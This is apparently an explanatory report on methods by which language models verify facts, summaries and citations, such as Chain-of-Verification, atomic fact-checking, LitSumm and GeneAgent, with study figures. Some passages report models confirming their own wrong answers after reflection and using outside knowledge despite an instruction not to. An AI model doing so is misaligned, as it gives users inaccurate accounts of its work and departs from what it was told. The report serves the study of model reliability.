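Starting a new conversation removes the history that inflated scores in the essay experiment, but it is unclear whether this helps the model find errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. A review in a new conversation found 27% of the errors, compared with 28% for a single review in the original conversation. The review in a new conversation raised fewer false alarms, but its overall advantage over the single review was not statistically significant. It did significantly better than a second review in the original conversation, which found 23%.

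These results warrant caution because Song discarded one run whose records could not be verified, and the remaining records do not include the model's raw output. In addition, the errors were planted, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

A different model might fill some of those gaps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions and measured how much more likely an answer was to be right once a checking model had approved it. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from another family, meaning a separately developed line of models. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

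Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added reviewers from OpenAI and Google to the experiment with planted errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

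*Hard2Verify* (2025) also found that ability matters when checking difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all detected errors more easily in the answers of Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Sonnet 4 had difficulty detecting errors in the stronger models' answers.

### Errors that different models share

Two models can approve the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express how often this happens in terms of each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*1 and *p*2, and *ρ* is the correlation, then

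share of false claims that both accept = *p*1*p*2 + *ρ*√(*p*1(1 − *p*1)*p*2(1 − *p*2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. Suppose the author accepts 25% of false claims.

| Checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| Different family | 25% | 0.26 | 11.1% |
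| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 7.2% |

The two correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models from five families. The tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation but barely changed the share of false claims that both probes accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. As in the table, a checker's accuracy can matter more than its family.

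They also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The user asks the model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether aspirin's effect on cyclooxygenase is reversible and whether it is irreversible. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The test doesn't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

The benefit of adding more models shrinks quickly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which by a standard formula makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagree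 on these judgments, so the figures may not apply to plain scientific facts.

Some evidence suggests that models share errors on scientific questions too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four GPT and Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions and found six that all four got wrong. The sample is small, and some of the questions may be faulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors. Agreement between accurate models may therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is right than their individual accuracy suggests.

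### Human spot checks

A person can estimate how many errors the loop has left by checking a random sample of claims against reliable sources. If 5% of the claims in a long text are false, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one false claim (1 − 0.95^20). It takes 59 claims to raise that chance to 95%. Finding no errors in 59 randomly chosen claims is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 5%, but any errors outside the sample remain uncorrected.

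The sample should come from the final version and include claims the model scored highly. Checking only low-scoring claims would miss the aspirin error, which had the highest score in the last round.

It should also be separate from any examples used to adjust the checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model judge whose prompt was tuned on 15 software projects. With that prompt, the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on those projects but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

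## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

Spot checks correct only the claims in the sample. Chain-of-Verification is a self-checking loop that tries to cover the whole draft by turning its claims into short questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided it into four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
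2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, so it had the facts but did not use them when it wrote the list.

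The main tests used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. When asked to list people of a given profession born in a given city, the model got only about 17% of the names in its first lists right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The method depends on this difference, which arises because recalling one person's birthplace is easier than listing everyone born in a city.

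### Hiding the draft from the checker

Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems showed that a proposed answer can strongly sway a checker. To test whether the draft has the same effect, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied what the prompt contained when the model answered the check questions. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a new prompt that omits the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft, so it cannot copy from the draft or from its other answers.

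The table shows the total number of names across 56 list questions, calculated from the published averages. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model wrote short biographies and an automatic checker estimated the share of correct facts.

| Version | Right names | Wrong names | Facts right in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 33 | 165 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 23 | 55 | 60.8% |
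| Two-step | 21 | 38 | not tested |
| Factored | 21 | 44 | 63.7% |
| Factored, with a separate comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft removed 11 to 17 more wrong names than the joint version did, but also about two more right ones. In the biographies, it added 2.9 percentage points. These differences are modest and the tests were small, but the differences were in the same direction on all the tasks.

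The version in the last row produced the larger gain in the biographies. It adds a prompt that has the model compare each original fact with the new answer and label the fact consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent before rewriting anything. The prompts also describe the answers as coming from "another source", although the same model wrote them.

The loop also discarded right answers. The two-step version lost more than a third of the right names along with about three-quarters of the wrong ones, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right answers relatively small. The loss was smaller for biographies, where the version with the separate comparison cut the number of wrong facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5 and the number of right ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

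The form of the question also affects accuracy. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names in the final answers were right when the factored version used open questions, compared with 19% when it used yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question repeats the claim to the model. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957.

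### Facts the model never learned

Chain-of-Verification in this form is intrinsic self-correction, so it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. A commercial system that searched the web did better on the rarest facts in the biographies, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding retrieval as the next step. They tested the method only on directly stated factual errors, not on faulty reasoning.

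Their results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 65B had not been trained to follow instructions, and its first lists were very poor, so there were many errors to remove. In the later comparison by Tie and colleagues, the method raised scores on some question sets and lowered them on others.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a successor that uses retrieved documents to answer the check questions. If its confidence in an answer falls below a set threshold, it retrieves more documents and tries again. It flags claims it cannot verify for the user to judge. The documents provide an external check, but a wrong answer with a high confidence score would not trigger another search.

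### Atomic fact-checking of medical answers

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to cancer treatment, with clinical guidelines as the source. They call the separate claims atomic facts, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".

The model first answers the question using the seven guideline passages that best match it. The loop then works as follows:

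1. Split: the model divides the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
2. Retrieve: a search program finds the seven passages closest to each fact.
3. Judge: the model labels each fact true or false from those passages. Patient details in the question also count as evidence, so the model doesn't reject a patient's age because no guideline mentions it.
4. Rewrite: the model corrects the facts it labelled false and judges them again, for up to three rounds.
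5. Reassemble: the model rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Searching again in the second step improved the results. Passages that match a broad question about treatment may not contain the dose or duration stated in one sentence of the answer.

Vladika and colleagues posted a first version of the work in May 2025. GPT-4o carried out every step in the main tests. Human experts then reviewed the facts, the verdicts and the final answers.

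| Question set | Questions | False facts caught | Flagged facts that were really false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real hospital cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The check caught 78% of false facts on the questions the researchers used to develop it, but only about half on the others. It rarely raised false alarms. The hospital cases came from meetings where specialists from several fields plan a patient's treatment. Judging by the published percentages, about 74 of the 519 facts in these cases were false, and the check caught about 34 of them and approved the other 40. About 86% of all the facts were right, compared with about 92% of those the check approved.

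Correction worked well once the check had found an error. In the hospital cases, rewriting improved 97% of the false facts the model flagged. The model also flagged about six true facts, and rewriting made one of them false. Repairs far outnumbered damaged facts, and the method is limited by the errors it misses. Vladika and colleagues attribute the answers that got worse to less relevant passages and to mistakes the model introduced while correcting.

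The paper's abstract reports improvement in up to 50% of answers and detection of up to 80% of hallucinations, but these figures come from different models and different questions. MedGemma 27B, a model adapted for medicine, detected 80% of hallucinations on the tuning set. GPT-4o, which achieved the 50% improvement, detected 25% of the hallucinations in the hospital cases, where there were so few that this was probably one out of four. One medically trained scientist, supervised by a physician, judged the answers behind the 50% figure. Four physicians, who did not know one another's ratings, reviewed the 60 prostate and breast cancer questions, where 10% of answers improved.

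Automated scores were less favourable. On the tuning questions, GPT-4.1 gave GPT-4o's answers an average correctness score of 66 out of 100 both before and after the loop. On AMEGA, a separate test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, the loop raised the scores of all 16 models in the main comparison, but it did not always beat Self-Refine, which criticises and rewrites answers without a source to consult.

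| Model | First answer | After atomic fact-checking | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

For GPT-4o, Self-Refine was significantly better than atomic fact-checking, probably because AMEGA awards points for what an answer should mention. Self-Refine can add a missing point, whereas atomic fact-checking examines only the statements already there. GPT-4o also judged the answers, so it was scoring its own writing. The small Llama model gained the most from the guidelines, perhaps because it had more errors to correct.

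Atomic fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens as the first answer alone. Vladika and colleagues did not test how well the model would do if it used the same number of tokens to write several answers and choose among them.

The loop can also show the reader which guideline passage supports each fact. In a test of this feature, the model ranked the right passage first in 75% of cases and in its top three in 91.9%. In a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues found that showing treatment recommendations as separate claims linked to guidelines greatly increased trust compared with traditional explanations. This trust is helpful when the verdicts are right, but a clinician who sees a tick beside every fact also has less reason to look for false ones that the check approved.

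### Three faults in a citation

A citation can be faulty in several ways, and a check that catches one fault may miss the others. For example, an answer about trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, might cite a paper for the claim that one year is the best length of treatment after surgery.

| Fault | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | No index contains the title | Search several indexes for the title and authors |
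| The paper exists but does not support the claim | It describes side effects and never compares lengths of treatment | Read the paper and look for evidence for this particular claim |
| The paper supports a weaker claim | It found two years no better than one, but did not test shorter treatment | Compare the claim's scope and certainty with the result |

The first check is mostly clerical. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks up each reference and compares its details with the record. On a test set of physics references, some with altered details and some invented, it classified 88.9% correctly. The best language model that was shown worked examples and judged the references directly scored 5.7 points lower. The system also beat models that could search the web.

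A reference to a real paper can look fabricated if its identifier is wrong. *Fabricated citations* reports an audit of 97.1 million references with identifiers from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The audit found a fabricated reference in one in 277 biomedical papers. To separate fabrications from wrong identifiers, the auditors counted a reference as fabricated only if none of four indexes had a record of the paper, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. If the paper existed under another identifier, they counted the reference as an error.

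Models with web search now seem to point to the wrong article much more often than they invent one. *AI models fail at medical citations* (Yesil Science, 2026) summarises a preprint in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles on cardiology. The reviews contained 8,050 references, and there were problems with 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude and 29.6% from Gemini. In 77% of the errors, a valid PubMed identifier led to a different article, while 0.6% were invented papers.

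A wrong identifier doesn't show that a real paper was cited for a claim it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes these references. The reference may name the right paper but give the wrong number, and the claim could still be well supported. A reference with a correct identifier may also be unrelated to the sentence before it.

Shin and colleagues also tested a checker based on Chain-of-Verification on 270 references that experts had classified. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. A reference that passed was about 99% likely to be sound, up from 77% before the check. Passing this check was much stronger evidence than the model's confirmation of a medical fact in the hospital cases. One reason may be that an identifier either matches the reference or doesn't, whereas judging a treatment claim requires interpreting a guideline.

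Matching bibliographic details cannot reveal the other two faults in the table. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of citations had every bibliographic detail correct, and treats that figure as an upper limit on reliable citations because it did not test whether the papers supported the claims. A Stanford audit of seven systems did test for support and, according to Everything PR News, found that between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the system, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

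To catch a real but irrelevant paper, the checker has to compare it with the claim. *MedProbeBench* (2026) prompts a model to judge "evidential support, not topical overlap". The model must reject a source that covers the same disease but lacks the specific percentage, marker or outcome in the claim. An abstract counts as evidence if it reports the finding explicitly, so the check could miss a limitation that appears only in the full paper.

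When a paper supports only a weaker version of a claim, a true-or-false check is more likely to miss the error, because the paper does contain relevant evidence. A third option helps. For example, the best version of Chain-of-Verification has a "partly consistent" label and keeps the part of the claim that the evidence supports. For the trastuzumab claim, the correction would be that two years of treatment is no better than one.

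### A two-sentence answer

Splitting can turn a cautious claim into an overconfident one. If "the drug may cause nausea" becomes "the drug causes nausea", the checker tests a statement that isn't in the answer. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) therefore instructs the splitting model to keep negations, expressions of uncertainty and conditions such as "when taken with food". It also instructs the model to separate statements joined by "and", but separating them can be dangerous in medicine.

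This example uses a made-up answer about HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumour has too much of a growth-promoting protein called HER2. Trastuzumab targets that protein, and doxorubicin is a chemotherapy drug.

"After surgery, doctors normally give trastuzumab for two years. They can treat these patients with trastuzumab and doxorubicin together."

A model splits the answer into three claims, writes an open question for each and answers from guidelines without seeing the draft.

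| Claim | Check question | Answer from the guidelines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors normally give trastuzumab for two years after surgery | How long do doctors normally give it? | One year | False |
| Doctors can treat these patients with trastuzumab | Which drugs target HER2? | Trastuzumab, among others | True |
| Doctors can treat these patients with doxorubicin | Which chemotherapy drugs are options? | Doxorubicin, among others | True |

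The model changes "two years" to "one year" and leaves the second sentence alone. Every claim on its list is now true, but the answer still recommends giving the two drugs together. Both can damage the heart, and the risk is much higher when patients receive them at the same time, so doctors usually give one after the other. The model dropped the word "together" when it split the answer into claims, so it never checked that part. Readers who see that the model corrected the first sentence may even trust the second more.

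A review of the split could catch this before any fact-checking starts. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors examined 46 facts taken from 20 sentences. They judged whether each fact was faithful to its sentence and contained a single complete piece of information, and whether the facts together covered the whole sentence. The two claims about treatment would pass the tests for single facts but should fail the coverage test if the doctor notices what is missing.

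*MedScore* (2025) notes that the way a system splits an answer affects the answer's factuality score, and that researchers developed most such systems on biographies, where a claim is often a date or a place. In the example, the corrected answer scores 100% when split into three claims, but 75% when the split includes a fourth, that doctors can give the two drugs at the same time.

Splitting an answer into claims can also easily lose causes and sequences. In "The patient improved because she took the drug," both events may have happened, but the causal link may be false. Such errors are common in medical answers. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians examined the hallucinations that remained after the models reasoned step by step, and traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing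 rather than missing knowledge.

A second check of the whole answer might help. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* pairs a prompt about factual accuracy with another that looks for inconsistencies and contradictions. The second prompt would catch an answer that gives two different durations for the same treatment. It would probably miss the problem with the two drugs, because nothing in the text contradicts the advice to give them together. To catch that, the checker needs a question about the combination, such as how doctors should time the two drugs, and a source that answers it.

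Some claims can't be clearly judged true or false even after a careful split. Doxorubicin is an option for many patients with this cancer but may be unsuitable for someone with heart disease, so whether the third claim is true depends on the patient. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026), a study of how clinical experts verify medical claims from social media, found that many claims were too vague to match with clinical trials and that the labels were partly subjective. It recommends treating fact-checking as an exchange with the person asking. In the doxorubicin example, the checker would first have to ask whether the patient has heart disease.

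## Checking summaries and protocols against supplied papers

In atomic fact-checking, the system must find a relevant guideline passage before it can judge a claim. If the user supplies the paper that the text is about, the evidence is already in the prompt, and the model can check the text by reading the paper instead of relying on memory. With a data sheet for ampicillin in the prompt, for example, the model only has to notice that the sheet gives four oxygen atoms and the draft gives five. It can still misread the sheet, leave out something important or repeat a misprint.

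The LitSumm program runs this kind of check on a large scale. It produced 4,618 summaries of research on non-coding RNAs, which are RNA molecules that do not encode proteins (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2025). The summaries are for RNAcentral, a public database in a field with too few curators to write them by hand.

### From papers to a finished summary

LitSumm combines ordinary program code with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

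| Step | Performed by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find sentences | Program | Searches open-access papers for the RNA's name and extracts the sentences that contain it |
| Select sentences | Program | Keeps up to about 1,900 words |
| Write a draft | Model | Summarises the sentences and cites the papers they came from |
| Check references | Program | Applies five rules and sends faulty drafts back to the model, with up to four attempts |
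| Look for false statements | Model | Labels each statement true or false and explains why |
| Revise | Model | Rewrites the summary using those verdicts |
| Check references again | Program | Applies the reference rules to the final version |

An RNA needs at least five sentences to get a summary. For 1,704 RNAs, the search found more text than the limit allowed. For these, LitSumm usually grouped sentences with similar meanings and took typical ones from each group in turn, so that the selection covered many topics.

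The first prompt tells the model several times to cite its sources and forbids it to use outside information. The program then checks the draft against five rules:

- There is at least one reference for every two sentences.
- References use the identifiers of PubMed Central, an archive of free full-text papers.
- Every identifier is among those supplied with the selected sentences.
- References usually come at the end of a sentence.
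- No single citation contains more than half of all the references.

If a draft breaks a rule, the model receives a prompt about that mistake and rewrites the summary. After four unsuccessful attempts, the program flags the summary. The program runs these checks without the model. The third rule reliably catches invented identifiers because the program has the full list of permitted ones, but an identifier from the list passes even if it follows the wrong sentence.

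The model's own check is less clear-cut. Green and colleagues illustrate it with a summary of an RNA called CTBP1-DT.

| Statement in the draft | Verdict | The model's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certain regions near the start of the RNA regulate its expression | True | The source links these regions to the control of translation |
| These regions are crucial for the increased translation of CTBP1-DT after DNA damage | False | The source mentions translation of DDUP, not of CTBP1-DT |
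| The protein ETV5 influences CTBP1-DT levels | True | Researchers measured CTBP1-DT after changing the level of ETV5 |
| ETV5 may therefore regulate CTBP1-DT in response to DNA damage | False | The source does not connect ETV5 with DNA damage |

The model removed both statements it had labelled false. It was right to reject the last one, which combined findings from two papers into a mechanism that the selected sentences did not support. The other rejection was probably a mistake. DDUP is a small protein that cells make from the CTBP1-DT transcript, so producing DDUP means translating CTBP1-DT. Either the selected sentences did not explain this or the model missed it.

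The model's reason for accepting the third statement is also weak. The statement may well be true, but measuring an RNA after changing ETV5 does not show that the RNA's level changed.

### How many summaries passed

Writing and checking a summary took 29 seconds and cost five cents on average.

| Check | Passed at first | Passed after revision |
|---|---|---|
| References | 4,519 (97.9%) | 4,594 (99.5%) |
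| Model's search for false statements | 3,820 (82.7%) | 4,226 (91.5%) |

The reference loop fixed 75 of 99 faulty drafts. The model found false statements in 798 summaries and still flagged 392 of them after revision. The other 406 count as repaired because the model that wrote and revised them no longer flagged them, so some may still contain false statements. The pass rates also don't measure how many true statements the revisions removed.

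Green and colleagues write that RNAcentral does not display summaries in which the automatic checks found problems. But they also report that it displays summaries for 4,602 of 4,605 RNA sequences, which is hard to reconcile with the 392 summaries that still failed the model's check. Readers therefore can't assume that a displayed summary passed the check.

### Expert ratings

Four of the paper's coauthors rated a random sample of 50 summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 3 allowed one minor misleading statement, and a score of 2 meant up to two incorrect or misleading statements or one serious error.

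Green and colleagues report that 94% of the summaries were good or excellent. This figure probably comes from averaging the raters' scores, since each rater scored more than 6% of the summaries below 3.

| Rater | Summaries rated | Scored below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional curator | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| Second rater, experienced in RNA science | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Third rater, less experienced in RNA science | 50 | 7 (14%) |
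| Specialist in microRNAs, a class of short RNAs | 21 | 3 (14%) |

The curator reported false information in all nine summaries they scored below 3. Averaging scores can hide an error that only one person notices. Scores of 2, 4 and 5, for example, average 3.7.

The raters often disagreed. In the preprint of *LitSumm*, Green, Ribas and colleagues (2023) report a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 for the pair who agreed most, far below the 0.54 between human and model judges in the test-question experiment. They suggest that the raters disagreed because of differences in experience.

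The raters also judged each summary only against the selected sentences, and were told to ignore the full papers and anything they already knew. The ratings therefore measure faithfulness to the excerpts, so a summary could score 5 while repeating something the full paper contradicts.

### Errors that survived

Most of the poorly rated summaries either combined facts from several papers incorrectly or attached a reference to the wrong statement. Others overstated their evidence, for instance by calling an RNA a biomarker too soon. Green and colleagues explain that the model's check is poor at catching false inferences because the selected sentences often indirectly support them.

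In one case, the model expanded the abbreviation DFU to "diabetic foot ulcer", although the supplied text did not mention diabetes, feet or ulcers. This is a common meaning and may have been correct. The model evidently used information from its training despite the instruction not to, so supplying a source doesn't guarantee that everything in the summary comes from that source.

Sentence selection caused errors that the later checks could not detect. Suppose a paper says, "We expected LINC-A to slow tumour growth. It had no effect." LitSumm extracts only sentences that contain the RNA's name, so it would keep the first and drop the second. If the summary then linked LINC-A to slower tumour growth, the model checking that claim would find apparent support and no contradiction. Green and colleagues found that their method of selecting sentences by topic led to inaccurate statements of this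 kind, and advise against using it alone. They suggest searching separately for the passages relevant to each part of the summary.

A sentence can also follow every reference rule and still not make sense. The sample summary in *litscan summarization*, the documentation for LitSumm's code, describes a cattle RNA as "significantly up-regulated in the summer in comparison to Sahiwal". Sahiwal is a cattle breed, so the sentence compares a season with a breed. The sample cost less than a cent to produce, so it probably comes from an earlier version of LitSumm.

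The revision step can add new errors. If the model invents something when explaining a fault, it may put the invention into the summary when it revises. Green and colleagues call this feedback hallucination.

The automatic scores did not help find these problems. Green and colleagues tested ROUGE, which counts words and phrases that two texts share, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of their meaning. BERTScore correlated weakly with the curator's ratings (0.32) and not significantly with anyone else's. ROUGE correlated significantly only with the third rater's scores, and those correlations were negative (−0.32 and −0.29), so that rater tended to give slightly lower ratings to summaries that shared more words with the source. With so many combinations of raters and scores, a few weak correlations could easily arise by chance.

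These scores measure similarity, and a false summary can be very similar to its source. An error can be as small as moving a reference from one sentence to the next, which changes no words, or replacing "increases" with "decreases", which changes one word.

RNAcentral still shows LitSumm's summaries, with a warning that AI generated them. Green, Ribas and colleagues (2025), in *RNAcentral in 2026*, add that the system is too sensitive to papers that mention an RNA only in passing. They planned a second version for mid-2026 that would filter out such papers first, but RNAcentral (2026) did not announce it in its release notes up to October.

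### Extracting a laboratory protocol

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a guide by Valentin Romanov and Steven Niederer, describes a much smaller test with newer models. They gave three chatbots 2,671 words from the experimental section of a paper about iVSMCs, a type of blood vessel muscle cell grown in the laboratory, and asked, "What protocol was used for creating iVSMCs suitable for tissue engineering?"

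The section described the WALL protocol, which produced the cells, and a second procedure, which used them to build tissue. The correct answer was the WALL protocol, but the models usually misread the question and listed the paper's ingredients for building tissue.

Putting the question before the text solved the problem, probably because a language model processes text in order, so a question at the start can influence how it handles every sentence that follows. For complex requests to Gemini, Google recommends putting the question after the text.

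Romanov and Niederer then tested whether reflection could rescue the answers when the question came last. Their prompt had four steps:

1. Reread the task.
2. Reread the paper and find a supporting quotation for every item in the answer.
3. Look for relevant information that the answer left out.
4. Write a corrected answer.

They ran each condition ten times per model.

| Model | Right without reflection | Right with reflection |
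|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | At most 3 of 10 | At most 3 of 10 |

Reflection was of limited use for ChatGPT-5.4, which reportedly confirmed its wrong answer in 70% of cases. Romanov and Niederer conclude that reflection made the model more confident in a wrong answer, which they consider worse than no reflection. They judged its confidence by how firmly it defended the answer, not by a numerical score. In a related test, ChatGPT-5.4 was the best at following instructions such as "do not explain". The researchers speculate that it may treat its earlier answer as another instruction, but they did not test this.

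For the other two models, "right" means the answer included the WALL protocol. Both also kept the ingredients for building tissue, so a user would still have to work out which part was the correction.

The second step of the prompt could not have exposed the mistake by itself, because the ingredients for building tissue were in the paper. The improvement more likely came from rereading the question or looking for missing information. Rereading the question before the paper also recreates the order that had worked originally. Romanov and Niederer did not compare the reflection prompt with simply repeating the question, so the other steps may have been unnecessary.

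Extra attempts alone would not explain the gain. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is right 30% of the time, a majority vote over seven independent answers would be right only about 13% of the time, because voting makes a model's usual mistake more likely to be chosen. Going back to the paper evidently improved accuracy in a way that voting could not.

The result also goes against the guide's own advice to run reflection in a new conversation. The prompt asked each model to verify its "previous response" in the same conversation, and two of the three corrected themselves.

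### What ten runs can show

The improvements for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are unlikely to be due to chance. If reflection had made no difference, gaps that large would appear in fewer than one in 300 experiments. The exact rates are much less certain. Nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 55% to nearly 100%. For ChatGPT-5.4, seven false confirmations in ten are compatible with a true rate of 35% to 93%.

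All the runs used the same question and the same paper. A thousand more would give a precise success rate for that question but would not show how often reflection helps with other protocols. Romanov and Niederer also chose a prompt order that they already knew caused mistakes, so most answers were wrong before reflection. The three models gave at most six right answers between them at that stage, too few to estimate how often the reflection prompt would make a right answer wrong.

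### Misreading, omission and faulty sources

Newer models still make errors when summarizing papers that are in the prompt. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists errors in model-written summaries of a research paper. One summary named Claude instead of GPT as the model with the smallest gap from human references. Another replaced "position bias", a preference based on the order of the answers, with "verbosity bias", a preference for long answers. Both errors use terms that fit the subject, so a reader without the paper open would have little reason to doubt them.

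Models also overgeneralise. Romanov and Niederer cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which model-written summaries of scientific articles were five times as likely as human-written ones to contain overgeneralisations. A typical overgeneralisation would turn "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". A true-or-false check can miss this change, as with the trastuzumab claim.

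Checking a summary statement by statement also misses omissions, and some checks are designed to ignore them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt for a deployed model judge that compares AI-written clinical notes with transcripts. The prompt tells the judge not to flag transcript information missing from the note. Such a judge could approve a note that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy.

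A summary can also mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested clinical trial summaries by three models, with one annotator scoring 51 pairs of outputs. The models had a mild tendency to present results favourably, with an average score of 2.71 for selective reporting on a scale where 3 meant fully faithful. All three also regularly added claims that the annotator could not trace to the trial record.

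A check for omissions has to start from the source paper. The model would first list the paper's main results, harms and limitations, then look for each one in the summary. The third step of the protocol prompt was a simple version of this check. The check still depends on the model identifying what is important, and it cannot recover sentences that a program like LitSumm removed before the model received the text.

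Comparing a summary with its source also can't show that the source is sound. Romanov and Niederer tested whether models would detect an obvious fault by joining the introduction of a paper about shape-memory alloys to the results and conclusion of a paper about hydrogel sensors. They tested nine models on the document, with five runs per condition. When the questions were in the same prompt as the document, every model detected the mismatch in every run.

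When the document came first and a separate prompt asked how its parts were connected, only Qwen3.5-Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.4 reported in all five runs that the parts did not belong together. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash never did, and their answers accepted the question's implication that the parts were connected. When the prompt instead asked whether the article flowed naturally and whether anything stood out, DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the problem in one of five runs and Gemini 3 Flash in two.

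Most faults in real papers are less obvious than this, and finding them often takes information from outside the paper, such as a failed replication or a retraction notice. LitSumm's search tool monitors retractions and removes the affected papers from its results. According to RNAcentral, journals retracted about 1,000 of the articles in the three months before March 2024. LitSumm would still have to rewrite any summary that already relies on a removed paper.

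## GeneAgent: checking gene descriptions against biological databases

For the summaries and the laboratory protocol, the prompt already contained the evidence. But a biologist with a list of genes usually has no single paper that explains what the genes have in common. GeneAgent, a system from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has GPT-4 propose an explanation and then checks it against expert-maintained databases.

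An experiment that measures the activity of thousands of genes typically produces a list of genes, such as those that are more active in drug-resistant tumours. Researchers use gene-set analysis to try to work out what the listed genes do together. The standard method, enrichment analysis, compares the list with categories in databases such as the Gene Ontology (GO), which assigns genes to named biological processes. If a category contains 200 of 20,000 genes, a random list of 50 genes will include 0.5 of them on average, so a list that includes ten probably has something to do with that process. Enrichment analysis can return only existing categories. A language model can suggest any name for what the genes do and explain it, but it can also make up a function.

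### From a list of genes to a checked name

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, illustrate the system with a list that includes ERBB2, FGFR2 and KRAS. ERBB2 is the gene for HER2, the protein that trastuzumab targets. GeneAgent works in four steps:

1. Generation: GPT-4 proposes a name for the shared process, here "RTK signaling", and writes several paragraphs about the genes. RTKs (receptor tyrosine kinases) are proteins on the cell surface that pass on growth signals.
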